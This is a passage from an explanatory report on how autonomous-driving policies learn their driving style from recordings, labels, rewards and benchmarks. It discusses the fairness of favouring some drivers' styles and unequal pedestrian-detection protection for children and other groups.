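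The graders' idea of good driving also affected how the car treated traffic law. Teslarati, a website that covers the company, reported that switching from written rules to imitating human drivers let the car get around obstacles, even if that meant breaking some rules. Shroff demonstrated this to Musk with bins, debris and upturned traffic cones. In the earlier delivery truck example, a grader who approved of drivers crossing the double line would teach the car to cross it, without anyone deciding how much clear road it needed.

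The selection of training data continues after release. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), describes hundreds of Tesla workers in Utah who mark good and bad driving in video from cars using FSD and send problems to engineers. At least five of the nine former labellers Reuters interviewed said they routinely saw the cars speeding, according to The Next Web (2026), which adds that speeding was a low priority. Nine former employees may not be typical, and their accounts do not show how Tesla used each clip. If they are right, however, the order in which engineers fix faults also affects the car's driving style, because uncorrected faults remain part of it.

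The location of the recordings also affects the car's driving style. Peterson reported in The Information that Tesla had noticed problems with FSD in San Francisco's Sunset District, and that its success might depend on perfecting the software in places like that. Collecting more examples from a difficult neighbourhood is an obvious remedy, but it also gives more weight to how people drive there.

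### Labelling a style

To offer several driving styles, a developer needs to know which style each recording shows. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 clips of real driving from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. The clips came from a collection that its makers describe as covering more than 16 drivers, a small group whose age, sex and background may not match the public's.

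The researchers gave each clip two provisional labels. One came from rules about speed, acceleration and distance, which differed between situations such as merging and turning. The other came from a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about video in words and may carry biases from its own training. They asked it, for example, whether the car appeared cautious given the movement of pedestrians. A clip was classed as aggressive if either label was aggressive, but as conservative only if both were. All other clips were classed as normal, and people checked the difficult cases.

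If each source independently called 20% of clips aggressive and 20% conservative, the combining rule would label 36% aggressive and only 4% conservative. Real judgements agree more often than independent ones, so the effect would be smaller. Hao and colleagues chose the rule because their checks showed that the model often confused conservative driving with normal driving. But a team that worried more about missing cautious drivers could have reversed the rule and labelled the same clips differently.

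Other teams define aggression differently. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) first picks out aggressive driving with thresholds on speed and time to collision, then sorts the rest. It classified 628 examples of car-following as 183 aggressive, 307 moderate and 138 conservative. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an adjustable policy using a score that rises with speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, closeness to it and distance from the lane line raise the score further. Wang and colleagues classified drivers by the share of time they spent following the vehicle ahead closely or closing in on it quickly.

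These definitions can contradict each other. Someone driving fast with a five-second gap scores high on the STAGE measure but may count as cautious in HAD-Gen. Under the STAGE rule, a driver who moves well over to give a parked car more room could gain points for leaving the lane. Liu and colleagues say users can change the rule, but most passengers using the resulting slider would never see the rule.

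Zheng and colleagues tested whether StyleDrive's labels described the driver. Clips labelled conservative had a median speed of 0.45 m/s, slower than walking pace, and in 77.5% of them the car was moving at less than 2 m/s. Many of the drivers were probably waiting at a light or in a queue. After the researchers accounted for the type of scene, the labels explained only another 3.7% of the variation in the cars' acceleration, braking and jerk. A policy trained on these clips to drive cautiously might mostly learn to stay stopped.

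Knowing which of the 16 drivers had produced a path explained another 23%. All the human drivers together counted as one of the 16, so this does not show that individual people have stable styles. The driver's identity explained only 0.5% of the variation in speed, compared with 46% for sideways jerk. But each path covered only a few seconds from the same starting speed, so the drivers had little time to diverge. Their speeds could differ much more on a longer trip.

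### People told how to drive

In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the labelling problem by telling people which style to use before they drove. Fifteen participants used a driving simulator connected to CARLA. Each drove a set of routes three times, in random order, with different instructions each time, so differences between the three drives could not come from the driver or the road.

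| Instruction | What participants had to do | Participants' mean speed | Policy's mean speed on test routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Keep a low target speed and yield whenever possible | 9.8 mph | 11.3 mph |
| Neutral | Obey traffic law and drive at a reasonable speed | 13.2 mph | 12.3 mph |
| Aggressive | Drive as fast as possible without crashing, tailgate and cut off merging vehicles | 17.5 mph | 13.5 mph |

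The policy keeps a separate library of recordings for each style. At every step, it finds the two most similar moments in the chosen library and uses them as examples of what to do next. Changing the style only requires searching a different library. On one route, the aggressive version overtook a cyclist at once, while the conservative version waited behind.

The policy's driving varied less with style than people's did. Participants drove 79% faster when told to drive aggressively than when told to drive conservatively, while the policy drove about 20% faster. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the routes were different. Part of the policy's training data came from a rule-based driver with no particular style, which may have made its three versions more alike. A competing policy with StyleDrive-like labels changed its speed by only 6%, which fits the suspicion that such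 labels carry little information about style.

Overall driving scores, which combine progress with penalties for crashes and violations, were 89.6 for the conservative version, 87.6 for the neutral one and 88.7 for the aggressive one. The researchers tested each version alone among simulated traffic and have not yet studied how several of them would interact with each other or with people, so the scores do not establish that aggressive driving is harmless.

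The drivers were also acting out the researchers' idea of aggression when told to tailgate, in a simulator where nobody could get hurt. The method therefore yields cleaner labels than StyleDrive, but it moves the value judgement into the wording of the instructions. "Yield whenever possible" is only one view of conservative driving, and another team might have asked for smooth, predictable driving.

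### An adjustable style

Zheng and colleagues later built a policy with a continuous control instead of three settings. They used six existing driving policies as teachers and, for each one, trained a small add-on that shifts a shared planner towards that teacher's behaviour. A coefficient between 0 and 1 determines how much of the shift to apply, and users can blend several teachers.

With the most assertive teacher, raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 increased typical peak acceleration fivefold and the researchers' assertiveness score from 0.47 to 3.24, where 0 is the human reference. With the smoothest teacher, the assertiveness score fell to 0.05. The standard benchmark score stayed above 0.90 throughout. One blend of an assertive and a smooth teacher scored 0.954 on the benchmark, slightly above the 0.948 for the recorded human driving.

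This control's effect on passengers is clearer than its effect on people outside the car. The assertiveness score measures hard acceleration, braking and jerk, while a separate score measures how close the car comes to others. The original teachers left larger gaps than the human reference, but every add-on left smaller ones. A passenger could therefore choose the smoothest style and get a gentle ride that still passed closer to other people than a human driver would. The researchers treat the proximity score as preliminary because most test scenes were open roads with little interaction, and they say it remains unclear whether the policy can control proximity separately.

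The benchmark also rewards progress, and the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. An assertive setting can therefore gain points for covering more ground without causing a driver to brake in alarm or a pedestrian to step back.

### Driving without human examples

In self-play, a policy practises in simulation among copies of itself, without human drivers, so its style has to come from the reward. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. They rewarded it for reaching its goal and keeping to its lane, and penalised it for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and moving abruptly.

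Each simulated road user had its own random weights on these aims. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run traffic lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. As with the adjustable policy that Wei and colleagues trained, the driving style can be changed later by changing the weights. Lowering the weight on red lights, for instance, makes the policy more likely to run them. With weights that put everyone's safety first, the simulated cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, although they were driving among copies of themselves.

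The policy also beat specialised rivals on three outside benchmarks, which define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark has no penalty for running red lights, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. A developer who chooses between policies by their scores partly adopts the priorities of whoever wrote the benchmark.

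PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that cooperative behaviour, such as yielding to a merging vehicle or waiting for a clearer gap, emerges on its own in self-play. Some cooperative behaviour does emerge, but it may not match what people expect. Sisask and colleagues did not reward their self-play policies for giving way to pedestrians. In 64 simulated scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39%. When the person was already crossing, it drove past in front of them in 15% of scenes and behind them in 71%.

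The same researchers had two copies of their policy each drive a car where a side road met a main road. The cars never collided in 63 scenes, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. That works well enough when both cars have the same habit, but it could be dangerous with a human driver on the main road who expects priority.

### Half an hour of human driving

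Even a small number of human examples can correct some of this. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave a self-play policy 1 point for reaching its destination, took away 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and let it practise for the equivalent of about 63 years. It drove fast and went through narrow gaps.

The researchers attribute this haste to discounting, a standard technique that makes later rewards worth less. Suppose each tenth of a second of delay reduces a reward by 1%. A 1-point reward for arriving is then worth 0.68 points after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4 seconds. If a crash subtracts 1 point, discounted in the same way, the faster trip scores higher on average even with a crash risk of up to about 11%, compared with no risk on the slower one. Designers can therefore also trade safety against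 time through the discount rate, perhaps without noticing.

To slow the policy down, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a separate network to imitate a small sample of human driving. They then repeated the self-play with a penalty for departing from what that network would do:

training loss = self-play loss + λ × difference from the human copy.

The coefficient λ sets how strongly the human examples influence the car's driving. In tests on 10,000 short scenes with recorded human traffic, 30 minutes of examples reduced the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. Three hours reduced it to 0.6%, and the share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. The average trip took 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. In the researchers' videos, the car also kept larger gaps and yielded more at junctions. However, it left the road more often, in about 1.4%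 of scenes with the 30-minute sample compared with 0.6% without it.

Those thirty minutes influenced the policy far more than their share of the training time would suggest, so the choice of a small sample can matter a great deal. The researchers copied only the Waymo vehicle that had recorded each scene, not the motorists around it, because its driving was usually the best available. Half an hour of tailgating would presumably have shifted the policy in the opposite direction, although they did not test that.

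### Other places, other norms

The value of copying human drivers also depends on where they drive. Ibanez-Guzman, Taourarti and colleagues, most of whom work for Renault, point out that driving data reflect local customs, respect for the law and attitudes to risk as well as the roads. Most datasets come from the northern hemisphere, and the researchers warn that cars trained on them may perform badly in poorer countries and widen existing differences in road safety. They give no measurements to support this.

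A developer might have four hours of recordings from a city where drivers yield at crosswalks 90% of the time for each hour from a city where they yield 30% of the time. A policy that copies the pooled data and cannot tell the cities apart would yield 78% of the time in both. Pedestrians in the first city would find the car less considerate than local drivers. In the second, drivers behind the car might not expect it to stop.

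Training separately for each city would help the car fit in with local traffic, but in a city where drivers fail to stop for pedestrians, the car would learn to do the same. Some local habits, such as who goes first when two lanes merge, are worth copying because everyone is safer when road users expect the same thing. But failing to stop for pedestrians mainly moves risk and delay onto them. Both kinds of habit appear in the recordings in the same form, and the imitation loss does not distinguish between them.

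Local assumptions can enter a driving policy even when its training uses no human recordings. The Tartu map that Sisask and colleagues used has a single symbol for stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated every line marked with that symbol as a yield line, and their reward gave the cars no incentive to stop at stop signs. This simplification was reasonable for Tartu but led to traffic violations elsewhere. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed in CARLA, the car had nobody to yield to, but 14% created a dangerous situation.

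### What designers can still change

The recordings limit what a policy can learn by imitation alone. Kieto's car had no examples of overtaking, so a style control would have had none to reproduce. Designers could add overtaking with new recordings, for which they would have to choose the drivers, or with self-play, for which they would have to write a reward.

When the data contain a range of behaviour, designers can shift the car's driving style within that range fairly easily by reweighting clips, searching another library or changing a coefficient. The shift may be smaller than the setting's label implies, as the PersonaDrive speeds suggest, or it may change the ride without giving a cyclist more room. Designers would have to measure the effect on people outside the car separately.

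Developers can also put a fixed limit on the finished policy. At 20 m/s, a 1-second gap is 20 m, so a 22 m minimum, one of those in the earlier Mobileye example, would stop the car from copying the close followers exactly. But a policy that had learned the full spread of human gaps would still spend 30% of its time at or near that minimum, so the choice of drivers still determines how often the car follows that closely. For behaviour without an agreed minimum, such as how long to wait for someone hesitating at a crosswalk, the car's habits depend almost entirely on the examples and rewards its developers chose.

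## Whether it is unfair to favour one group's driving style

When developers choose which recordings a car should copy, they also choose whose driving it copies. If a developer keeps only the most patient clips, and women or older people are overrepresented in those clips, the car will drive a little more like those groups and a little less like the young men whose clips the developer dropped. Some people would call this favouritism, and others a sensible preference for patience. Their disagreement depends partly on how much the groups differ.

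### Differences in driving style

*Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (Haselberger, Schick and Müller, 2024) reviews earlier research in which men were more likely than women to speed, brake hard and corner fast, and younger people drove faster than older people. In questionnaires, women tended to describe their driving as more patient, anxious or distracted, while men described theirs as faster, riskier or angrier.

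The researchers' measurements show a weaker pattern. They had 45 men and 17 women drive the same 72 km route in southern Germany, and the sexes did not differ significantly in basic measures of acceleration. Men cut into bends early more often, in 5% of bends compared with 2%, while women's hardest braking began more abruptly. The women also reported a slightly higher preferred speed on the motorway, 151 km/h against the men's 145. The researchers used a questionnaire to sort the drivers into six styles, such as careful, angry and anxious, and each style included both men and women. Some of the differences between the sexes may be due to chance, because the researchers calculated 180 indicators of driving behaviour. If they compared the sexes on all of them, chance alone would produce about nine "significant" results.

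Some studies find much larger gaps. In a virtual-reality simulator, 93 men averaged 67.1 km/h and 31 women averaged 57.5 km/h, according to *Predicting driving speed from psychological metrics*. The standard deviation within each sex was about 9 km/h, slightly less than the gap between the averages. If the speeds followed a bell curve, a woman picked at random would still drive faster than a man picked at random about 23% of the time.

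The usual pattern can also weaken or reverse. In *Investigating the Effect of Social and Cultural Factors on Drivers in Malaysia*, which recorded 30 people on real roads, women drove faster than men. *Determinants of self-efficacy of driving behavior among young adults in the UAE* found that men in a simulator broke the speed limit about twice as often as women. But when participants came across an accident, men's and women's speeds differed by only about 1 km/h, while UAE nationals drove 13 km/h faster than expatriates. In *Differences in traffic safety behaviours between male and female drivers*, a study of self-reported habits, men reported more speeding overall, but women were more likely to report exceeding the limit by over 30 km/h on faster roads. The paper suggests that women may have been more willing to admit it.

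Age affects how people follow other cars. *Population distributions of time to collision at brake application during car following* analysed more than 2.6 million brake applications from everyday driving. Drivers aged 18 to 20 braked with less time left before they would have hit the car ahead than drivers over 30 did, and the differences by age and sex were greater above 40 mph.

Most of these comparisons treat a driver's style as fixed. *Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead describes each driver's style as a mixture, such as 20% calm, 50% normal and 30% aggressive. The researchers recorded 100 people driving in Changchun, China, cut the recordings into ten-second pieces, and used a statistical model to sort the pieces into the three styles. On highways, one driver was aggressive more than 90% of the time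 and another less than 10%.

In this study, women drove aggressively much less of the time than men, and drivers in their twenties drove aggressively more of the time than those aged 31 to 50. Drivers in their fifties were calm in the city but aggressive on highways. People with less than five years' experience were calmer than more experienced drivers, which is hard to reconcile with the result for young drivers. The sample may explain some of this. It included only 17 women and 11 people aged 30 or under, and 57 of the 100 participants drove buses, taxis or ride-hailing cars for a living.

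The idea of a mixture is useful here because developers select clips, and even an aggressive driver supplies some calm ones.

### Fatal crashes per mile

In 2022, American men driving cars and other passenger vehicles were in 2.2 times as many fatal crashes as women, but they also drove about 1.5 times as many miles. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026) gives the rates per 100 million miles.

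| Driver's age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| 20–29 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 30–59 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 60–69 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 70 and over | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Over all ages, the rate is about 2.8 for men and 1.9 for women. Age makes a bigger difference than sex for most of adult life, and women in their twenties had a higher rate than men aged 30 to 59. The reversal among the oldest drivers may not be reliable, because the mileage comes from a travel survey. In 2016–17, men over 70 had the higher rate, 2.8 compared with 2.1 for women, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2023 Males and females* (2025).

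Fatal crash rates are also low for everyone. At the rates for ages 30 to 59, a man who drove 500,000 miles would have about a 1.1% chance of being in a fatal crash, and a woman about 0.7%. Someone's sex is therefore a very poor predictor of whether they will ever be in one.

These figures also reflect more than driving style. They count every driver involved in a fatal crash, including those who did nothing wrong. Among drivers killed in 2023, an estimated 33% of men and 24% of women were over the usual American alcohol limit. A driving policy can learn a drunk driver's swerving from its data, but the part of the gap between men and women that comes from drinking has no bearing on which sober driving the policy should copy. Frailty affects the numbers too, since a crash that bruises a 25-year-old may kill an 80-year-old.

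### What datasets record about drivers

Developers would usually lack the information to tell whether a driving dataset favours one group. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (Kidmose, Kidmose and Zou, 2025) reviews six public datasets that researchers use to identify drivers from a car's internal data. Only one included the drivers' age, sex and ethnicity. These are not training sets for self-driving cars, but one would expect them to have better records of who drove than most driving datasets do.

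Researchers studying self-driving datasets have paid more attention to the people filmed than to the person driving the recording car. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled the age, sex and skin tone of more than 90,000 people in commonly used datasets. Those labels can reveal whether a detection system was trained on enough images of children, but they don't describe the driver.

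Collecting more data about drivers could put their privacy at risk. Kidmose and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which researchers told 15 drivers apart with 100% accuracy from signals such as brake pedal position and steering angle. Adding age and ethnicity to such records would make it easier to work out who each driver was. A company could reduce this risk by publishing only totals for each group.

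### A filter that never uses sex

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 driving clips, 30% come from women and 70% from men. The developer keeps only clips that show cautious driving, based on speed and following distance. This leaves 40% of the women's clips and 25% of the men's.

| | Women | Men | Total | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips in the pool | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Clips that pass | 120 | 175 | 295 | 41% |

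If p is the women's share of the pool, and a and b are the pass rates for women and men, their share of the filtered set is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

The filter raised women's share of the clips from 30% to about 41% without using data on drivers' sex, and the developer may not know that the share changed. Most of the remaining clips still come from men. There are at least four ways to argue about whether this is fair, and they do not all lead to the same conclusion.

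### Representation

One objection is that the recorded drivers may not represent everyone the car affects. If most of them are young men, their habits become the standard for a car that everyone has to ride in or share the road with. Axios' *Women are less trusting of self-driving cars*, from 2019, reports a related complaint from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, that the mostly male designers of these cars had not asked women for input. The article gives this as one possible reason why 79% of women and 62% of men told the motoring organisation AAA that they were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. AAA did not ask people why, so this explanation is a guess.

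One reply is that changing the mix of men and women would barely change how the car drives. Given the simulator speeds above, a policy that learned the average speed of its driver pool would drive at 64.2 km/h if 70% of the pool were men and 62.3 km/h if half were. Keeping only the slower half of the original drivers, whatever their sex, would lower the average to about 56 km/h. The simulator study found an unusually large gap between the sexes, so in most data balancing the pool would have even less effect.

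It is also unclear why a driving habit should influence how autonomous vehicles drive in proportion to how many people have it. Many drivers tailgate, but few people think a car should tailgate to represent them.

A better argument for representation is that different groups of drivers encounter different situations, rather than that they have different habits. Someone who drives children to school every morning sees situations that a test driver on a night shift never does. If the pool leaves such people out, the car has fewer examples of a child running back for a forgotten bag. The reply also doesn't answer Broussard's complaint, which is about who gets consulted on the design. A woman who helps decide what counts as a good clip has far more influence on the car than one whose clip is in the pool.

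### Outcome

According to the argument from outcome, the developer should use whichever driving causes the least harm, regardless of who was driving. If the filter makes the car safer, the rise in women's share is a side effect that needs no defence. If a different filter were safer and lowered their share to 20%, that would be acceptable too.

This position is attractive, and most engineers would probably start from it, but developers cannot identify the safest driving style from a ten-second clip. A clip almost never contains a crash, so they have to use stand-ins such as speed, and the choice of stand-in affects who passes. The table of fatal crashes does not solve the problem, because it does not separate the effects of driving style and sobriety. Women aged 30 to 59 do well in it partly because they stay sober, so it is not enough to conclude that cars should drive like them.

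"Least harm" also needs a definition, since longer gaps may protect the people in front of the car while delaying those behind it. Supporters can answer that an imperfect measure of safety is better than copying all drivers, and that simulation and road tests can show whether the filter worked. That seems right, as long as the developer checks the result and doesn't assume that slow driving is safe.

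### Stereotyping

A developer might skip the filter and train only on women's clips. This shortcut would fail in the invented pool because it would keep 300 clips, only 120 of them cautious, and discard 175 cautious clips from men. The filter keeps all 295 cautious clips because it selects clips by how the car is driven.

The moral objection to the shortcut is that it treats each person as if they drove like the average member of their group. A patient man's driving counts as aggressive because other men are impatient, and a reckless woman's counts as careful. This would happen often because the groups overlap so much.

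The best reply to the charge of unfairness is that a man loses nothing when a developer excludes his driving because of his sex. Engineers routinely use group averages without insulting anyone. For example, they may give pedestrians longer to cross near a retirement home because older people tend to walk slowly, although some residents walk fast. A developer who selected drivers by sex would be doing bad statistics, but it is harder to say whom that would wrong.

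The reply fails when a company applies a group average to an individual customer. If a car started every woman on its gentlest profile and every young man on its fastest, many of them would get a ride that didn't suit them, and all would have been assigned a profile because of their sex or age. The company could instead ask passengers what they prefer, or learn from the settings each one chooses.

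### Indirect effects

Under European Union law, a neutral rule that never mentions sex can still amount to indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The caution filter affects men and women differently, since it rejects 75% of the men's clips and 60% of the women's. Someone could object that calling the filter neutral hides a choice between groups.

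This has some merit, because "caution" can reasonably mean more than one thing. In the German study, women's hardest braking was more abrupt than men's. If the developer had filtered for smooth braking, and 25% of the women's clips and 35% of the men's had passed, women's share of the clips would have fallen from 30% to 23%. Both filters are neutral as written, and a developer could defend either one as a preference for careful driving. Who passes can also depend on the road. In Changchun, the same filter would probably favour drivers in their fifties on city streets and count against them on highways.

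However, an unequal effect does not by itself disadvantage anyone, and removing it would make the car worse. To keep 295 clips with women's share at 30%, the developer would have to replace about 30 of the women's clips that passed with men's clips that failed. That would require sorting clips by sex, and the car would learn from less cautious driving just to preserve the ratio. A developer should instead try several definitions of caution, see who passes each one, and have a reason for the one it picks.

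### Who could have a complaint

In most disputes about fair selection, the people turned away lose something, such as a job, a loan or a university place. The recorded drivers lose nothing when a developer drops their clips. They don't get a worse car or a lower rating, and most will never find out. Drivers whose clips are kept gain nothing either. This is a strong reason to think the filter wrongs none of them.

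There are exceptions. If a company paid volunteers for each clip it accepted, women would earn more per clip submitted because of the filter, and men could reasonably ask whether the filter measured something that mattered. A company that advertised its car as "free of male driving" would insult careful men even though they would lose nothing.

The people with a real stake are those who ride in the finished car or share the road with it. No single driving style suits every passenger, so a brisk car could please one group and frighten another. If older women stopped using robotaxis for that reason, they would lose a useful service. Passengers can often fix this by choosing another driving profile. People outside the car can't choose its profile, so whether it treats them equally matters more than whose driving it learned from.

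### The comparison with insurance

Car insurance is the best-known example of a court ruling on the use of sex to predict risk. Insurers in many European countries used to charge young women less than young men because the women cost them less in claims. A 2004 EU directive required equal prices for men and women, but let governments allow a difference where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in March 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012.

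The court objected that the exception had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. It did not find that the statistics were wrong. In guidelines on the ruling, the European Commission explained that insurers could still use factors correlated with sex, provided those factors affect risk in their own right. For example, an insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even if men tend to drive cars with bigger engines.

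Applied to training data, this would suggest that developers should not select clips by the driver's sex but may select them by speed or following distance. That rule is sensible, but insurance gives it only limited support. Careful young men used to pay higher premiums because of other young men's crashes, whereas a driver loses no money when a developer discards their clip.

Insurers also have an excuse for considering a driver's sex that developers lack. An insurer quoting a new customer has not seen that person drive, so sex may add some information. A developer has the driving on video and can judge from it whether a clip is cautious, without guessing from the driver's sex.

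Equal treatment also burdens different people in the two cases. After the ruling, insurers could no longer give young women a discount for being a lower risk, so young women bore some of the cost. If a developer kept men's and women's shares equal by accepting less cautious clips, the added risk would fall on anyone the car might hit. The analogy works much better for robotaxi customers, because a ride is a service and the 2004 directive covers access to services. A company that gave men and women different rides because of their sex might well have to defend itself under the same law.

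### Telling a model who is driving

Some newer systems use vision-language models to interpret the road. If a company gives such a model a description of the passenger to personalise the ride, the description might also affect how the model interprets the scene. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AutoTrust* with six models, four of them adapted for driving. Before a question about a street scene, they added a sentence such as "The ego car is driven by a young person" (the "ego car" is the one with the camera). They varied the driver's sex, age and race, and the car's brand, type and colour, then measured how much the models' accuracy changed.

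One question asked about the colour of the traffic lights, which doesn't depend on who is driving, but accuracy still varied with how the driver was described. Most models were more consistent across the sexes than across ages or races. Hua and colleagues suggest that this may be because they compared only two sexes, and a comparison of more groups leaves more room for a gap between the best and the worst.

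Brand made the most difference among the details about the car. A car's brand is as irrelevant to the colour of a traffic light as the driver's race, so some of the variation probably came from models being easily distracted by irrelevant text rather than from anything they had learned about particular groups. Adding a sentence about the weather in another city would have helped to distinguish these causes. Either one would endanger passengers if it led a car to misread a red light.

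The test is now mostly of historical interest. It used models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o-mini, and measured their answers to questions, so it does not show that any car would have driven differently. A newer benchmark, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), examines driving decisions, but it varies the pedestrian instead of the passenger. Researchers could repeat the earlier test on a current system by changing only the description of the passenger and comparing the paths the car plans. If a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old ask for the same driving profile, the paths should be identical.

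## Whether a car's caution is shared equally among people outside it

A driving policy with one risk setting for everyone can still put some people outside the car in more danger than others. The car brakes when its perception software reports a probability above a threshold, and that software may be worse at detecting some people. The policy can also yield less readily to one person than to another, even when the software detects both equally well.

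### One threshold, unequal protection

In this invented example, a car brakes when it estimates at least a 1% chance that someone is about to enter its path. Its detector works less well on small bodies. The estimate stays below 1% for 5 of every 1,000 adults who step out, and for 20 of every 1,000 children who do. The car follows the same rule for everyone, but it is four times as likely to fail to brake for a child who steps out as for an adult. The table compares this rule with three alternatives.

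| Rule | Threshold for adult-sized shapes | Threshold for child-sized shapes | Adults missed per 1,000 | Children missed per 1,000 | Needless stops per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for all | 1% | 1% | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| More caution for small shapes | 1% | 0.2% | 5 | 5 | 180 |
| More caution for all | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 | 5 | 320 |
| Less caution for large shapes | 5% | 1% | 20 | 20 | 60 |

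Using the same threshold for all is equal treatment, and using more caution for small shapes is equal protection. (The Munich planner's "equal treatment" principle is closer to equal protection, since it penalises differences in risk.)

The case for equal treatment is that a 1% chance of hitting a child counts as much as a 1% chance of hitting an adult. By the braking formula, a 1% threshold means that a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, and a 0.2% threshold means that it is 499 times as bad. Lowering the threshold only for small shapes therefore implies that missing a child is about five times as bad as missing an adult. Some people would accept that openly. Others would defend the lower threshold by arguing that everyone is owed a similar level of safety, and that children should not face greater risk because of a weakness in a detector that adults chose to put on the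 road.

Equality of risk can't be the only aim, because the last rule in the table achieves it by missing more adults, which is the levelling-down problem again. Someone who favours equal protection has to mean improving protection for the worse-protected group.

Part of the disagreement may be factual. If the software estimates a 1% chance that a child-sized shape is a child, but it is a child 3% of the time, the estimate is wrong and engineers should correct it under either principle. The choice between principles remains when the estimates are accurate but the evidence for small bodies is weaker, so that more real children fall below the threshold.

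Equal protection is also difficult in practice because a car can't be more careful around a child it has not detected. It can lower its threshold for reacting to small shapes, but it will then brake for more bins and dogs. If the detector finds nothing at all, a lower threshold doesn't help, and the car can only be more careful where children are likely to be. For example, slowing from 30 to 20 km/h outside a school would roughly halve its stopping distance.

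### What pedestrian detectors miss

The best-known evidence of unequal detection is now mainly of historical interest. In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. They labelled the people in the images by age and sex, and used existing labels for skin tone. In the revised version of the paper, the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults, a difference of 20.14 percentage points. The difference was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night. Miss rates for men and women differed by only 1.19 points overall.

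The paper's first version reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones, but the revised version puts the gap at 0.44 points. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for almost all of the original gap, with differences of about 30 points each. The gap averaged about a quarter of a point across the other six, so new results for YOLOX and RetinaNet alone could explain the change. The age gap barely changed between versions, and all eight detectors showed it in the first.

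These rates come from single images, but a car takes many images a second, so they do not mean that it would miss a quarter of adults. Repeated images reduce the danger for everyone, but they can make it less equal. If detection in each image were independent, a car would miss about 0.08% of adults (0.24⁵) and 1.6% of children (0.44⁵) after five images. Children would then be about 20 times as likely as adults to be missed, up from nearly twice as likely in a single image. The true ratio is probably much lower than 20, because a van that hides a child in one image usually hides the same child in the next.

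The first version also shows why the gap between children and adults is a poor basis for choosing a detector. The CSP detector had the smallest gap, about 13 points, but it missed half of the children. Faster R-CNN had a gap of 21 points and missed 28% of them. Choosing CSP for its smaller gap would leave both children and adults less safe.

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size, because children fill fewer pixels and detectors struggle with small objects. A shortage of examples may also contribute. When Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled people in six driving datasets, only about 1% were children, and wheelchair users made up less than 0.1% of each dataset. People with dark skin made up 12% and 18% of the two datasets recorded at least partly in the United States, but no more than about 3% of the others. Developers can collect more examples, and *PMMA* (2026) offers a dataset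 for detecting people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. Even with more examples, distant children will still fill few pixels, though better cameras would help.

Later studies have not settled whether detectors are biased by skin tone. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that its detector did better on darker skin by every measure but one. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found no significant bias by perceived gender, ethnicity or skin tone in YOLO11, a widely used general detector, but it did not use driving images. The evidence for a general bias against dark-skinned pedestrians is therefore weaker than the 2023 headline suggested, although a particular detector could still have one.

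A pedestrian's pose and visibility may matter as much as the differences people usually ask about. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, people with their legs together, and people whose lower legs were hidden. A pedestrian seen from the side is often crossing in front of the car, and parked cars hide the legs of people about to step out.

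The study also shows that miss rates depend heavily on the confidence threshold. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7% of pedestrians when the researchers counted every detection, and 61% when they counted only those with a confidence score of at least 0.75. Cascade R-CNN missed 1% and 11%, respectively. It had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, so accuracy and fairness do not always conflict.

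### What lidar does and does not answer

Some people in the industry reply that self-driving cars cannot discriminate by race. In *'No reason' self-driving cars would be racist, says safety expert*, Matthew Avery of Thatcham Research, a British car safety body, said that visual sensors see the world in "more or less uniform tones of grey" and that radar and lidar tell people, cyclists and vehicles apart by their shape and movement. He was responding to a Law Commission warning that automated cars might struggle to recognise dark-skinned faces in the dark.

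The reply is strongest for lidar and radar, which emit their own signals and locate a person by distance and shape. If they detect someone the camera has missed, that person's skin colour matters much less. The reply is weaker for cameras, because a dark figure against a dark background is still hard to see in greyscale. It also gives no reassurance about a car that relies on cameras alone.

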